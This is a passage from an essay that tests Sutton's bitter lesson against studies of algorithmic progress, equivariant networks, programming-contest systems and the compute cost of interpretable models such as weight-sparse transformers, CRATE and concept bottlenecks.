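Most of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute each. All of them together, including the change of architecture, cut the compute small models needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

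The important exception was the move from the LSTM to the transformer. An LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a network that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. A transformer can look back directly at the earlier words. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each, where C is training compute and the error is the part above a floor of 1.9:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
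- transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer has the larger exponent. Setting the two errors equal gives the compute each needs for the same result:

| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOPs) | Compute the transformer needs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^19 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 49 |
| 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^19 | about 340 |

The transformer is the same in every row, but the factor by which it reduces the compute needed nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who made this comparison at 10^16 FLOPs would have found a sevenfold saving and had no reason to expect a saving of several hundredfold at larger scales.

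Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the largest training runs of 2023, added estimates for other improvements, and estimated a total gain from algorithms of 3,360 times since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes that depend on scale: the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. A developer limited to 10^16 FLOPs might have gained only about 20 times from algorithms, less than the 32 times expected from ten years of Moore's law.

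The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest LSTM runs used roughly 10^17 FLOPs, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curve to about 100,000 times more compute. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter, with the measured error at 10^16 FLOPs held fixed, puts the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

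The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network on each input. The series gains about 63% in efficiency a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to an ordinary transformer its advantage stays at a factor of 2, which counts as no progress. Applying one old invention with more compute can therefore look like a series of new inventions.

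This supports Sutton's view that the methods worth having are those that improve with computation. It also makes the division between compute and algorithms partly arbitrary, because the transformer produces its saving only with enough compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the expected growth in compute may also have led researchers to develop algorithms that favour large scale. If so, the record partly reflects what researchers chose to work on, and they may have given methods suited to a fixed compute budget less of a chance.

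### Algorithms that people understand

Some of the best evidence for human-designed methods comes from outside machine learning. Ho and colleagues describe a contest between old and new SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical statement true. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. Two decades of better algorithms therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

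Linear programming, which finds the best way to divide limited resources under fixed constraints, has a similar history. Between about 2001 and 2020, better algorithms made its solvers 9 times faster and better hardware made them 20 times faster. For the harder version, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, better algorithms made solvers 50 times faster over the same period. People designed these methods and can explain how they work. The methods are consistent with Sutton's lesson because they are general, and the same solver can schedule aircraft or plan a factory's output. But they show that understood methods can keep improving for decades alongside the hardware.

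In the studies of AI, a single total for "algorithms" can include a general learning method, a built-in fact about the task and a better way to filter text. A high share for algorithms therefore doesn't show that human knowledge of the task contributed much, and such knowledge may have been useful even where the share for compute was high. None of these studies recorded whether people understood the systems. The rule for dividing compute between model size and text is simple enough to work out on paper, but following it produces a better model that is still opaque.

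The multiplier of 340 is also not a legibility cost, because people understand what a trained LSTM has learned hardly better than they understand what a transformer has learned. But it shows why a legibility cost measured in small models could be misleading. If understandable models have a smaller scaling exponent than opaque ones, a modest cost at 10^16 FLOPs could become very large at 10^22. To find out whether they do, researchers would need to train understandable models at several levels of compute and fit a curve to the results, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the LSTM.

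## Controlled comparisons with and without built-in structure

Since about 2020, researchers have trained networks with and without a piece of built-in structure on the same task and compared them at several levels of compute or data. These comparisons show whether the structure gives a constant advantage, improves the scaling exponent or raises the loss floor. The historical record contains few such experiments.

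### Convolution against transformers

Convolution processes every part of an image the same way and assumes that nearby pixels are related. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) removed most of this built-in structure in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Their Vision Transformer cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 squares, converts each square into a list of numbers, and feeds the lists to an ordinary transformer as if they were words in a sentence. Any square can influence any other from the first layer.

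The network even had to learn how the squares fit together. It started with an arbitrary list of numbers for each position, which training adjusted. After training, neighbouring squares had similar lists, as did squares in the same row or column. Giving the network two-dimensional positions by hand did not improve it significantly.

The researchers trained both kinds of network on 9, 30, 90 and 303 million labelled photographs from a Google collection to find out how much data the transformer needed to make up for the missing assumptions. With 9 million, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute. With 90 million or more it did better, and the same was true of a larger pair of networks. The convolutional networks also levelled off sooner, as they would if convolution helped mainly when data was scarce.

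The compute experiment used the whole collection so that the amount of data would not limit the results. It covered seven convolutional networks, six transformers, and five hybrids that processed the image with convolution and then a transformer. The transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the compute that the convolutional networks needed to reach the same accuracy. The hybrids were slightly ahead of the pure transformers at small compute budgets, but their lead disappeared in larger models. This fits Sutton's account, in which built-in knowledge helps at first and then stops helping.

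The convolutional networks in this study were ResNets, an older design, and Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, suspected that the comparison was unfair. They worked at Google DeepMind and took a newer, purely convolutional family called NFNets. They trained these networks on about 4 billion labelled images, with budgets from 400 to 110,000 core hours on TPU-v4, a Google AI chip, and then briefly on ImageNet. The table compares their largest network with the best published transformers:

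| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Estimated TPU-v4 core hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

The NFNets and the transformers tied. The NFNets' error on held-out images fell steadily as compute grew, with no plateau in the range tested. Their small lead in core hours depends on the hardware, because their design suits the TPU-v4. On the previous chip, NFNet-F7+ would have needed about 250,000 core hours, compared with 210,000 and 230,000 for the first two transformers in the table. The transformer results also came from other teams, which used a slightly smaller version of the image collection.

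The plateau of 2020 therefore probably came from the ResNets or the way Google trained them, not from convolution itself. If convolution limits accuracy, the effect is too small to see at 90% accuracy. Smith and colleagues write that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. This reading is reasonable, but it differs from Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back. Convolution is a built-in assumption, and keeping it did not measurably reduce accuracy.

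Other work narrowed the gap by improving both convolutional networks and transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined many known design improvements in a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, which competed well with the then-leading vision transformers. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) recounts how a transformer called DeiT challenged the belief that transformers need enormous collections of images. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested many networks of both types, all trained only on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories, on recognising objects from separate dots or line segments. The convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and the transformers 31.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Better training methods have thus removed much of convolution's early advantage on small datasets.

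The Vision Transformer still assumes that the pixels within each square belong together. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes a transformer that drops this assumption and treats every pixel as a separate input. A 224 × 224 image then has 50,176 inputs instead of 196. Since a transformer compares every input with every other, the number of comparisons rises by a factor of about 65,000. Engineers may therefore keep built-in structure because it makes the calculation feasible, whether or not it helps the network learn.

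### Colliding objects

Photographs have only approximate symmetries, but physics has exact ones. If someone rotates a whole scene, including the direction of gravity, the objects in it move as they did before, just rotated. An equivariant network has this symmetry built in.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested the benefit of building equivariance into a network, using simulated scenes of three to ten rigid objects falling and colliding. The networks received the objects' positions at two successive moments and had to predict the next positions. One network was a standard transformer, and the other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar layout but stores positions and directions in a form that guarantees equivariance to rotations, reflections and shifts.

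The team trained networks of several sizes at each budget from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOPs and fitted a scaling law to the best error for each amount of compute C:

- standard transformer: 1.03 × C^(−0.268)
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 × C^(−0.236)

The equivariant network's error was about half the standard transformer's at every budget. The two exponents are too uncertain to tell apart, so the advantage looks constant. According to the two formulas, the standard transformer needs about 21 times the compute to match an equivariant one trained with 10^16 FLOPs, and about 12 times to match one trained with 10^18.

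These multipliers compare the number of calculations, not training time. Two networks with the same FLOP count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant network performs many small operations that leave the processor idle. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of a twelvefold advantage. Brehmer and colleagues think better software could speed up the equivariant network, but until someone writes it, a developer paying by the hour might not gain much.

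The standard transformer also had human knowledge built into it. The researchers made both networks average their predictions over each object so that it moved as one rigid piece. Early tests showed that this improved results substantially. They also restricted half of each network's attention to parts of the same object. The experiment therefore measures the value of adding one more true assumption to a system that already had several.

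A second series fixed compute at 10^18 FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant network's lead widened as data became scarcer. But the standard transformer caught up when the researchers trained it for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples. This technique, data augmentation, uses the same human knowledge of symmetry but puts it into the data. It made no difference when the network saw each example only once, so in this experiment it matched the equivariant network's data efficiency but not its compute efficiency.

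### Molecules

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found something stronger than a constant advantage. Their networks predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, which chemists otherwise compute with slow quantum-mechanical methods. The training set had 34 million samples. All four types of network use message passing, in which each atom repeatedly collects information from its neighbours, but they treat rotation differently. The errors in the table come from the fitted scaling laws:

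| Network | How it handles rotation | Exponent | Error at 10^15 FLOPs | Error at 10^17 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Must learn it from examples | 0.142 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | Equivariant, with simple vectors | 0.173 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| eSEN | Equivariant, with more detailed geometric features | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

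The compute multiplier between the first and last rows follows from setting their errors equal. With M for the unconstrained network's compute and C for eSEN's, both in units of 10^15 FLOPs,

0.928 × M^(−0.142) = 0.703 × C^(−0.403)

If M is 100, C is about 2.5, and the unconstrained network needs roughly 39 times the compute. If M is 1,000, C is about 5.7, and it needs about 175 times the compute. The advantage of the built-in structure therefore grows with scale, contrary to the bitter lesson.

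The curves also cross, with GemNet-OC having a lower error than eSEN up to about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOPs and a higher one beyond that. A researcher who compared them using little compute would have chosen the wrong network for a large training run. But here the network with the lower error at scale, eSEN, has more geometry built in than the unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also fitted the curves to training hours on identical hardware, and the networks with more symmetry still improved faster. Slow software therefore does not explain this result, though it might explain the one for colliding objects.

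The size of the effect is puzzling. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh cite a theory by Sharma and Kaplan (2022) in which error falls faster when there are fewer quantities to learn. Under that theory, building in symmetry should help little with a large molecule, because orientation accounts for only three of its many coordinates, yet the exponent nearly tripled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that symmetry may do more than reduce the number of quantities to learn, and they leave the explanation to future theory.

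The four networks differ in other ways besides symmetry, which may be part of the explanation. GemNet-OC combines information from four atoms at a time, and the unconstrained network got worse when the researchers added layers. A cleaner comparison kept the eSEN design and increased only the detail of its geometric features, which again improved the exponent. But every version of eSEN is equivariant, so this test shows the benefit of more detailed features, not of equivariance itself.

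The study also tried building in the symmetry as a soft preference. During training, the unconstrained network received five random rotations of each molecule, with a penalty when its predictions did not rotate to match. This left the exponent for compute unchanged and made each training example take six times as much compute. Wilson's soft preferences worked well in his examples, but this one did not bring the benefit that the equivariant designs did. Other penalties might do better, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested only one in full.

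They used little compute by industry standards, widening each network until it filled the memory of a single 40-gigabyte GPU. They left out the plain transformer because its training became unstable. They also tuned the networks unevenly, searching for good settings for three of them at a size of about a million weights but taking eSEN's from earlier papers.

Uneven tuning can distort a comparison because a badly chosen training recipe can make an architecture look bad. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) therefore fits a separate recipe for each language-model design it compares. It reports better scaling exponents from changes such as growing the model, which suggests that exponents can improve without knowledge of the task.

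*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) compares a transformer with EquiformerV2, an equivariant network, at predicting the properties of materials. At high compute, the transformer's error was eight times that of EquiformerV2. The transformer also needed much more compute before it began to learn at all. The experiments produced too little data to fit a reliable curve for it, so the gap might shrink or grow at larger scales.

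Particle physicists face the same uncertainty. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) cites a comparison on fixed-size datasets in which equivariant transformers beat standard ones at classifying jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It adds that built-in structure usually increases the compute needed for each step, so it must reduce error more than using the same total compute to train a less compute-intensive network on more data. The ranking can also depend on whether physicists count FLOPs, GPU-hours, energy or the number of distinct jets.

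### Networks that learn the symmetry

Several prominent systems have nevertheless dropped equivariance. AlphaFold 3 left out its predecessor's machinery for handling rotations and relies on data augmentation instead. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that equivariant architectures offered no benefit.

AlphaFold 3 dropped the symmetry built into AlphaFold 2, but the two models differ in too many other ways to show how much the symmetry helped. Dropping it is still what we would expect if its advantage were constant, because a developer with enough compute can give up such an advantage for a simpler design.

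Apple's *SimpleFold* (2025) removes more of the special design. It predicts protein structures with general-purpose network blocks that learn the symmetries from data, and it improves steadily as the model and dataset grow. The largest version, with 3 billion weights, is competitive on standard tests. But Apple trained it largely on structures predicted by earlier systems, including AlphaFold 2, so some of its accuracy may come from geometry that people designed into those systems.

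Unconstrained networks have also caught up with equivariant ones in the task that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that unconstrained networks trained on large datasets match the best equivariant networks in accuracy and speed. They needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, which largely offset the difference. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) uses a general-purpose transformer and adds a training objective that encourages equivariant internal features. The architecture doesn't guarantee equivariance, but its designers still supplied the symmetry through the training objective.

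These results are hard to reconcile with a multiplier that grows from 39 to 175. Those figures used a basic unconstrained network, and more refined versions may have better exponents. The equivariant curves may also flatten beyond the range of a single GPU. Equal accuracy at one scale does not show which curve is steeper, so a better exponent for equivariant networks remains plausible for small and medium budgets and unproven for large ones.

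Removing a true physical constraint can also make a network less useful in practice without raising its test error. In physics, the force on an atom is the slope of the energy, so a network can predict the energy and derive the forces from it. Predicting the forces directly is faster, but nothing then ensures that a simulated molecule conserves energy. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* reports that direct-force networks often did worse in practical use than energy-based ones, even when their test errors were equal or lower.

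### A guarantee around an opaque network

The guarantee of an equivariant network f is that, for every rotation g and every input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Rotating the input before running the network gives the same result as rotating the output afterward, and designers can prove this one layer at a time. If layers a and b both have this property, then for any rotation g, b(a(g·x)) = b(g·a(x)) = g·b(a(x)), so the two together have it, and so does a stack of any depth. The proof holds for any weights and any input, so the network has the property before and after training, even for molecules unlike any in the data.

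Learning a symmetry from data does not guarantee it the way building it in does. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) checked many networks for physical consistency, on a scale where 1 means exact symmetry. Nearly all of the networks with built-in rotational equivariance scored 1.000, and none scored below 0.98. Three unconstrained families scored close to zero. Unconstrained networks can still match the accuracy of equivariant ones, but their users cannot count on getting the same energy for the same molecule in two orientations.

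The audit also covered mirror symmetry, which some of the equivariant designs leave the network to learn. Some networks trained on large datasets learned it and others did not, and the size of the dataset did not predict which. A person can know in advance that a network will have the symmetry only if it is built in.

The learned weights are still opaque, however. A chemist knows that turning a molecule by 90° will turn the predicted forces by 90°, but cannot explain why the network predicts a strong force on a particular atom. Both studies of equivariance show a net benefit from human design, at least when measured in FLOPs, but neither compares a network that people understand with one they don't.

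### Programming contests

Language has no exact symmetry, such as rotation, to build into a model. Developers of language models instead design the procedure around a model or the rewards that train it. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a hand-designed procedure with further training. The test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can earn partial credit by solving easier versions of a problem, called subtasks, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

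OpenAI's first entry, o1-ioi, was a language model with extra training in programming and a procedure that people had designed for the contest:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write test inputs, and group together the programs that give the same outputs on all of them.
3. Score each group by its test results and a learned measure of quality, and lower the score each time the system submits a program from that group.
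4. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtask.

The system scored 213 points. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. OpenAI later ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and the team submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. o3 scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

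Ratings on the contest website CodeForces separate the steps more finely:

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training in programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 without the procedure | 2724 |

The full procedure added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, and 285 of them came from the simplest step, which discards programs that fail the public tests. Further training gave a larger gain than the whole procedure. o3 also learned part of the procedure for itself. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' answers.

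This supports Sutton's claim that learning overtakes hand-built strategy, but it does not isolate the cause. o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and for the IOI test it also had newer training data. The paper does not report how o3 would have scored with the old procedure, so the hand-designed steps might have become useless or might have raised its score further. The result is no evidence of a raised floor, because a constant advantage could produce the same result when one model is so much stronger than the other.

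Researchers at Nvidia have since shown that such procedures still help. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 problems by generating many programs with an openly available model, then grouping and ranking them. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a newer procedure, GenCorrect, on two models. In each of five rounds, the model generates up to 200 programs, the system submits ten that differ from one another, and the model receives their scores before the next round.

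| Score on IOI 2025 (gold: 438.3) | Smaller model (30 billion weights) | Larger model (550 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| One program at a time | 291 | 304 |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| After five rounds | 468.2 | 502.0 |

The larger model gained 158 points from the later rounds, while the smaller one gained 108. This is the opposite of what we would expect if hand-designed procedures mattered less for stronger models. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is not exact, but it gives no sign that the procedure is close to becoming redundant.

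Five rounds also use far more computation than writing a single program. When the researchers took the best result on each subtask from 200 independent programs, ignoring the submission limit, the larger model scored 505, almost the same as with GenCorrect. GenCorrect's main contribution is therefore to reach a similar score within the limit of 50 submissions.

GenCorrect is also more general than OpenAI's procedure. The Nvidia team stopped splitting problems into subtasks and let the model decide which subtasks to work on. This greatly reduced the number of programs needed. GenCorrect is now mostly a search that proposes, tests and revises programs. As in chess and Go, people removed some knowledge of the task but kept a search they had designed.

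For the 2026 olympiad, the team added several contest-specific steps, such as generating 1,000 programs in the last round and ranking them on specially written tests. Under the contestants' time and submission limits, the system scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human score of 498.27. In five later runs, the general version averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The extra steps may have helped, but the 14-point difference is well within the variation between runs.

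### A reward that stopped mattering

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with 104 billion and one trillion weights, to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning without human-written solutions. The smaller model needed a hand-designed reward to start organising its reasoning into steps and checking its own answers, while the larger model began to do both without it.

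A reward of this kind is a preference, so it does not necessarily limit what the model can eventually do. The finding is consistent with an advantage that disappears with scale, rather than a higher minimum level of performance. The smaller model also seems to have been able to represent good reasoning but not to discover it. On a 2025 mathematics contest, it scored 63.5% after its first stage of reinforcement learning and 77.2% when it learned from solutions written by an already trained model. The larger model scored 83.3% after the first stage on its own.

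Tang and colleagues give little evidence about the reward itself. They mention it in passing and report no scores for either model with and without it. They also overstate their case when they write that scale makes hand-crafted heuristics "completely redundant", because they kept several in the model with one trillion weights. They rewarded answers in a fixed format, raised the permitted length of the reasoning in planned steps, and had the model cut redundant passages from its solutions before learning from them. When they tried a looser format rule on the smaller model, that model added endless garbled text after its answers.

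None of these rules contains any mathematics. Like GenCorrect, they are hand-designed and largely general, and people understand them even though the model they train is opaque. The larger model's reasoning is readable, with numbered steps and explicit checks. Tang and colleagues had another language model compare this reasoning with that of four rival systems on 90 problems, and it usually judged the larger model's reasoning easier to follow. But readable reasoning doesn't make the model an understood component, because the text may leave out much of the computation that produced the answer.

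OpenAI's contest entries come closest to replacing an understood component with a learned one. An engineer could trace why o1-ioi submitted a program by looking up the program's group, test results and score, although one part of that score came from a learned function. People can read the checks o3 wrote for itself, but they did not choose those checks and cannot predict when o3 will use them. On the same olympiad, o3 scored 183 points more than o1-ioi, but an unknown share of that difference comes from o3's extra training.

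## Direct measurements of what understandable models cost

The equivariance experiments compared one opaque network with another, so they could not show what is lost by making a network understandable. A few studies do vary how understandable a model is, using models that learn nearly all of their content from data, as ordinary networks do. This separates what is lost by making a model readable from what is lost by having people write its content.

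### Transformers with very few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated computations. One hypothesis, superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many units, so that the concepts overlap. If this is right, the overlap is a kind of compression, and a network that did the same work without it would have to be much larger.

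Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks that have little room to tangle. The OpenAI team worked as follows:

1. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to predict the next piece of Python code. After each training step, a program set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.
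2. They wrote 20 small prediction tasks, each with two possible answers.
3. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it while every other unit stayed fixed at its average output. The set had to reach an error of 0.15, roughly what a model gets by giving the right answer a probability of 86%.
4. They counted the connections in each of these sets, which they call circuits.

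The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the network, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the current position. The model predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single one if it is negative. The model learned this procedure in training, and a person can check it one connection at a time.

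A second circuit shows that such an account can also predict mistakes. The model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. In a simplified version, two open brackets in 20 symbols average 0.10 and one averages 0.05, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. If the nested list grows to 100 symbols, its average falls to 0.02 and the model should wrongly predict one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

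### A multiplier of 100 to 1,000

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If the price of compute halves every two years, a developer with a fixed budget would reach a given level of performance 13 to 20 years later with sparse models.

Gao and colleagues attribute part of this to their present methods, though they do not estimate how much. Many units stop responding during training and become useless. Training probably also tries too few choices of which weights to keep. The researchers had ideas for faster software but mostly did not pursue them, because rebuilding their code would have slowed the research.

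The rest comes from the way computers multiply. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second in circuits designed for solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits. The surviving weights are scattered among zeros, so a program that skips the zeros has to use the slower circuits. At these speeds, it must skip about 94% of the multiplications to run as fast as a program that skips none. The sparsest models easily exceed that share, but working out how to adjust their weights still involves multiplying two full blocks. A chip designed for sparse networks would help, but it would need extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place. Gao and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely to reach the capability of the strongest models.

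The multiplier applies to one way of making a network readable, and another way could probably use less compute. In a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the extra training compute a "terrible cost" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train special models in order to get clean circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes either making the training more efficient or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. In a first attempt at extraction, the team trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a learned translation between their internal signals. Changing the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark.

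The multiplier could also grow with compute, as the LSTM's did, and whether it does matters more for the bitter lesson than its present size. Larger sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They did not fit scaling exponents for the sparse and dense models, so their results don't show whether the multiplier grows.

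### How much the extra compute buys

Small circuits are only a proxy for understanding. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But he also showed that the search can find circuits the model does not use. He set a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the circuit for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

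In another test, the model read sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, and many of the circuits he found seem to do so. They failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, so the sparse models may still be easier to understand. The figure of 16 is less reliable because it depends on a search of this kind.

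Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One rule was that the next word follows "import" or "from". To test a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this restored at least 75% of the lost performance and switching the weight on everywhere else restored no more than 25%. Rules that applied to more than half the text did not count.

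| Model | Weights with a rule that passed on new text | Weights with a rule that passed reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages leave out the weights that are zero. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, and sparsity raised the share about sixfold. The rules can mention only nearby words, so some weights may have a simple role that no rule could express. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. By this measure, a developer who used 100 times the compute would still get a model in which most of the nonzero weights have no reliable description. Such a model falls well short of an understood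 component, and a fully understood one could take even more compute.

### White-box transformers

Other researchers have tried to make the design of each layer understandable, and leave the individual weights as training finds them. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, started from a formula for what a good internal description of an image should look like, and derived a network called CRATE from it. The formula to maximise is

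R(Z) − R_c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

where Z is the set of numbers that describes the patches of an image, R(Z) is roughly the number of bits needed to store them as one collection, and R_c(Z) is the number needed after sorting them into a few simple groups. ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero numbers, and λ sets how heavily they count against the result. A description scores well if sorting saves many bits and most of its numbers are zero. Each CRATE layer takes one step to improve the grouping and another to make the numbers sparser. The first step turns out to look much like a transformer's attention. Training then learns the groups from data.

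Yu and colleagues reported that CRATE performed very close to ordinary vision transformers, but later figures showed a larger gap. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives ImageNet accuracy of 70.8% for the base-sized CRATE and 84.0% for the base-sized Vision Transformer. The two models differed in size, since one type of block in the transformer had eight times as many weights as its CRATE counterpart. Making CRATE larger raised its accuracy by only half a percentage point, which looked like the plateau Sutton describes.

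Yang and colleagues removed the plateau by redesigning the one block that caused it. They gave the sparsifying step many more patterns to choose from, let it use different patterns for reading and writing, and added a shortcut around it. With a better training recipe as well, their large model reached 85.1%, against 85.2% for a large Vision Transformer. The comparison somewhat favors CRATE, because its model cut each image into smaller patches, which takes more compute. The new block is also closer to the ordinary transformer block that CRATE had replaced, although Yang and colleagues maintain that it keeps its mathematical meaning.

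A gap of 0.1 points is tiny, but people's understanding of CRATE is also limited. They know what each layer is for, much as they know that an equivariant network respects rotation, but they cannot tell from the learned patterns why it mistook a dog for a wolf. Some evidence suggests that CRATE's parts are easier to interpret. Its features tend to outline the objects in a picture without being trained to do so, and *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) reports higher interpretability scores for a CRATE language model than for GPT-2. The gap is best read as the performance lost by using a principled layer design.

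### Concept bottlenecks

A concept-bottleneck model first estimates a list of properties that people chose, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. Pang Wei Koh, Thao Nguyen and colleagues described the method in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In their bird classifier, one network estimates 112 properties, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second, simple stage uses them to pick one of 200 species. If the system names the wrong species because it got the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that estimate and run the second stage again.

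Koh and colleagues compared these models with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for a bottleneck model whose two stages were trained separately and 19.9% for one whose stages were trained together. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten properties that radiologists use, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 grades against 0.44. The knee result makes sense if the radiologists' list captures nearly everything that matters for the grade. A list of bird properties leaves out details that help distinguish similar species.

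The smaller loss on birds may be partly an artefact of joint training. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that jointly trained models can pass extra information through the list. An estimate of 0.71 for "red wing", where 0.70 would do, might carry information to the second stage that has nothing to do with wings. Separate training limits this, so the 6.5-point loss is probably the better estimate for birds. Even then, people understand only the second stage, because the network that judges wing colour from pixels is as opaque as any other. Someone also has to label thousands of photographs with the properties, and Brooks would want to count that work.

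### The legibility tax on written solutions

A separate question is how much accuracy a language model loses if people must be able to check the reasoning it writes out. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this on grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

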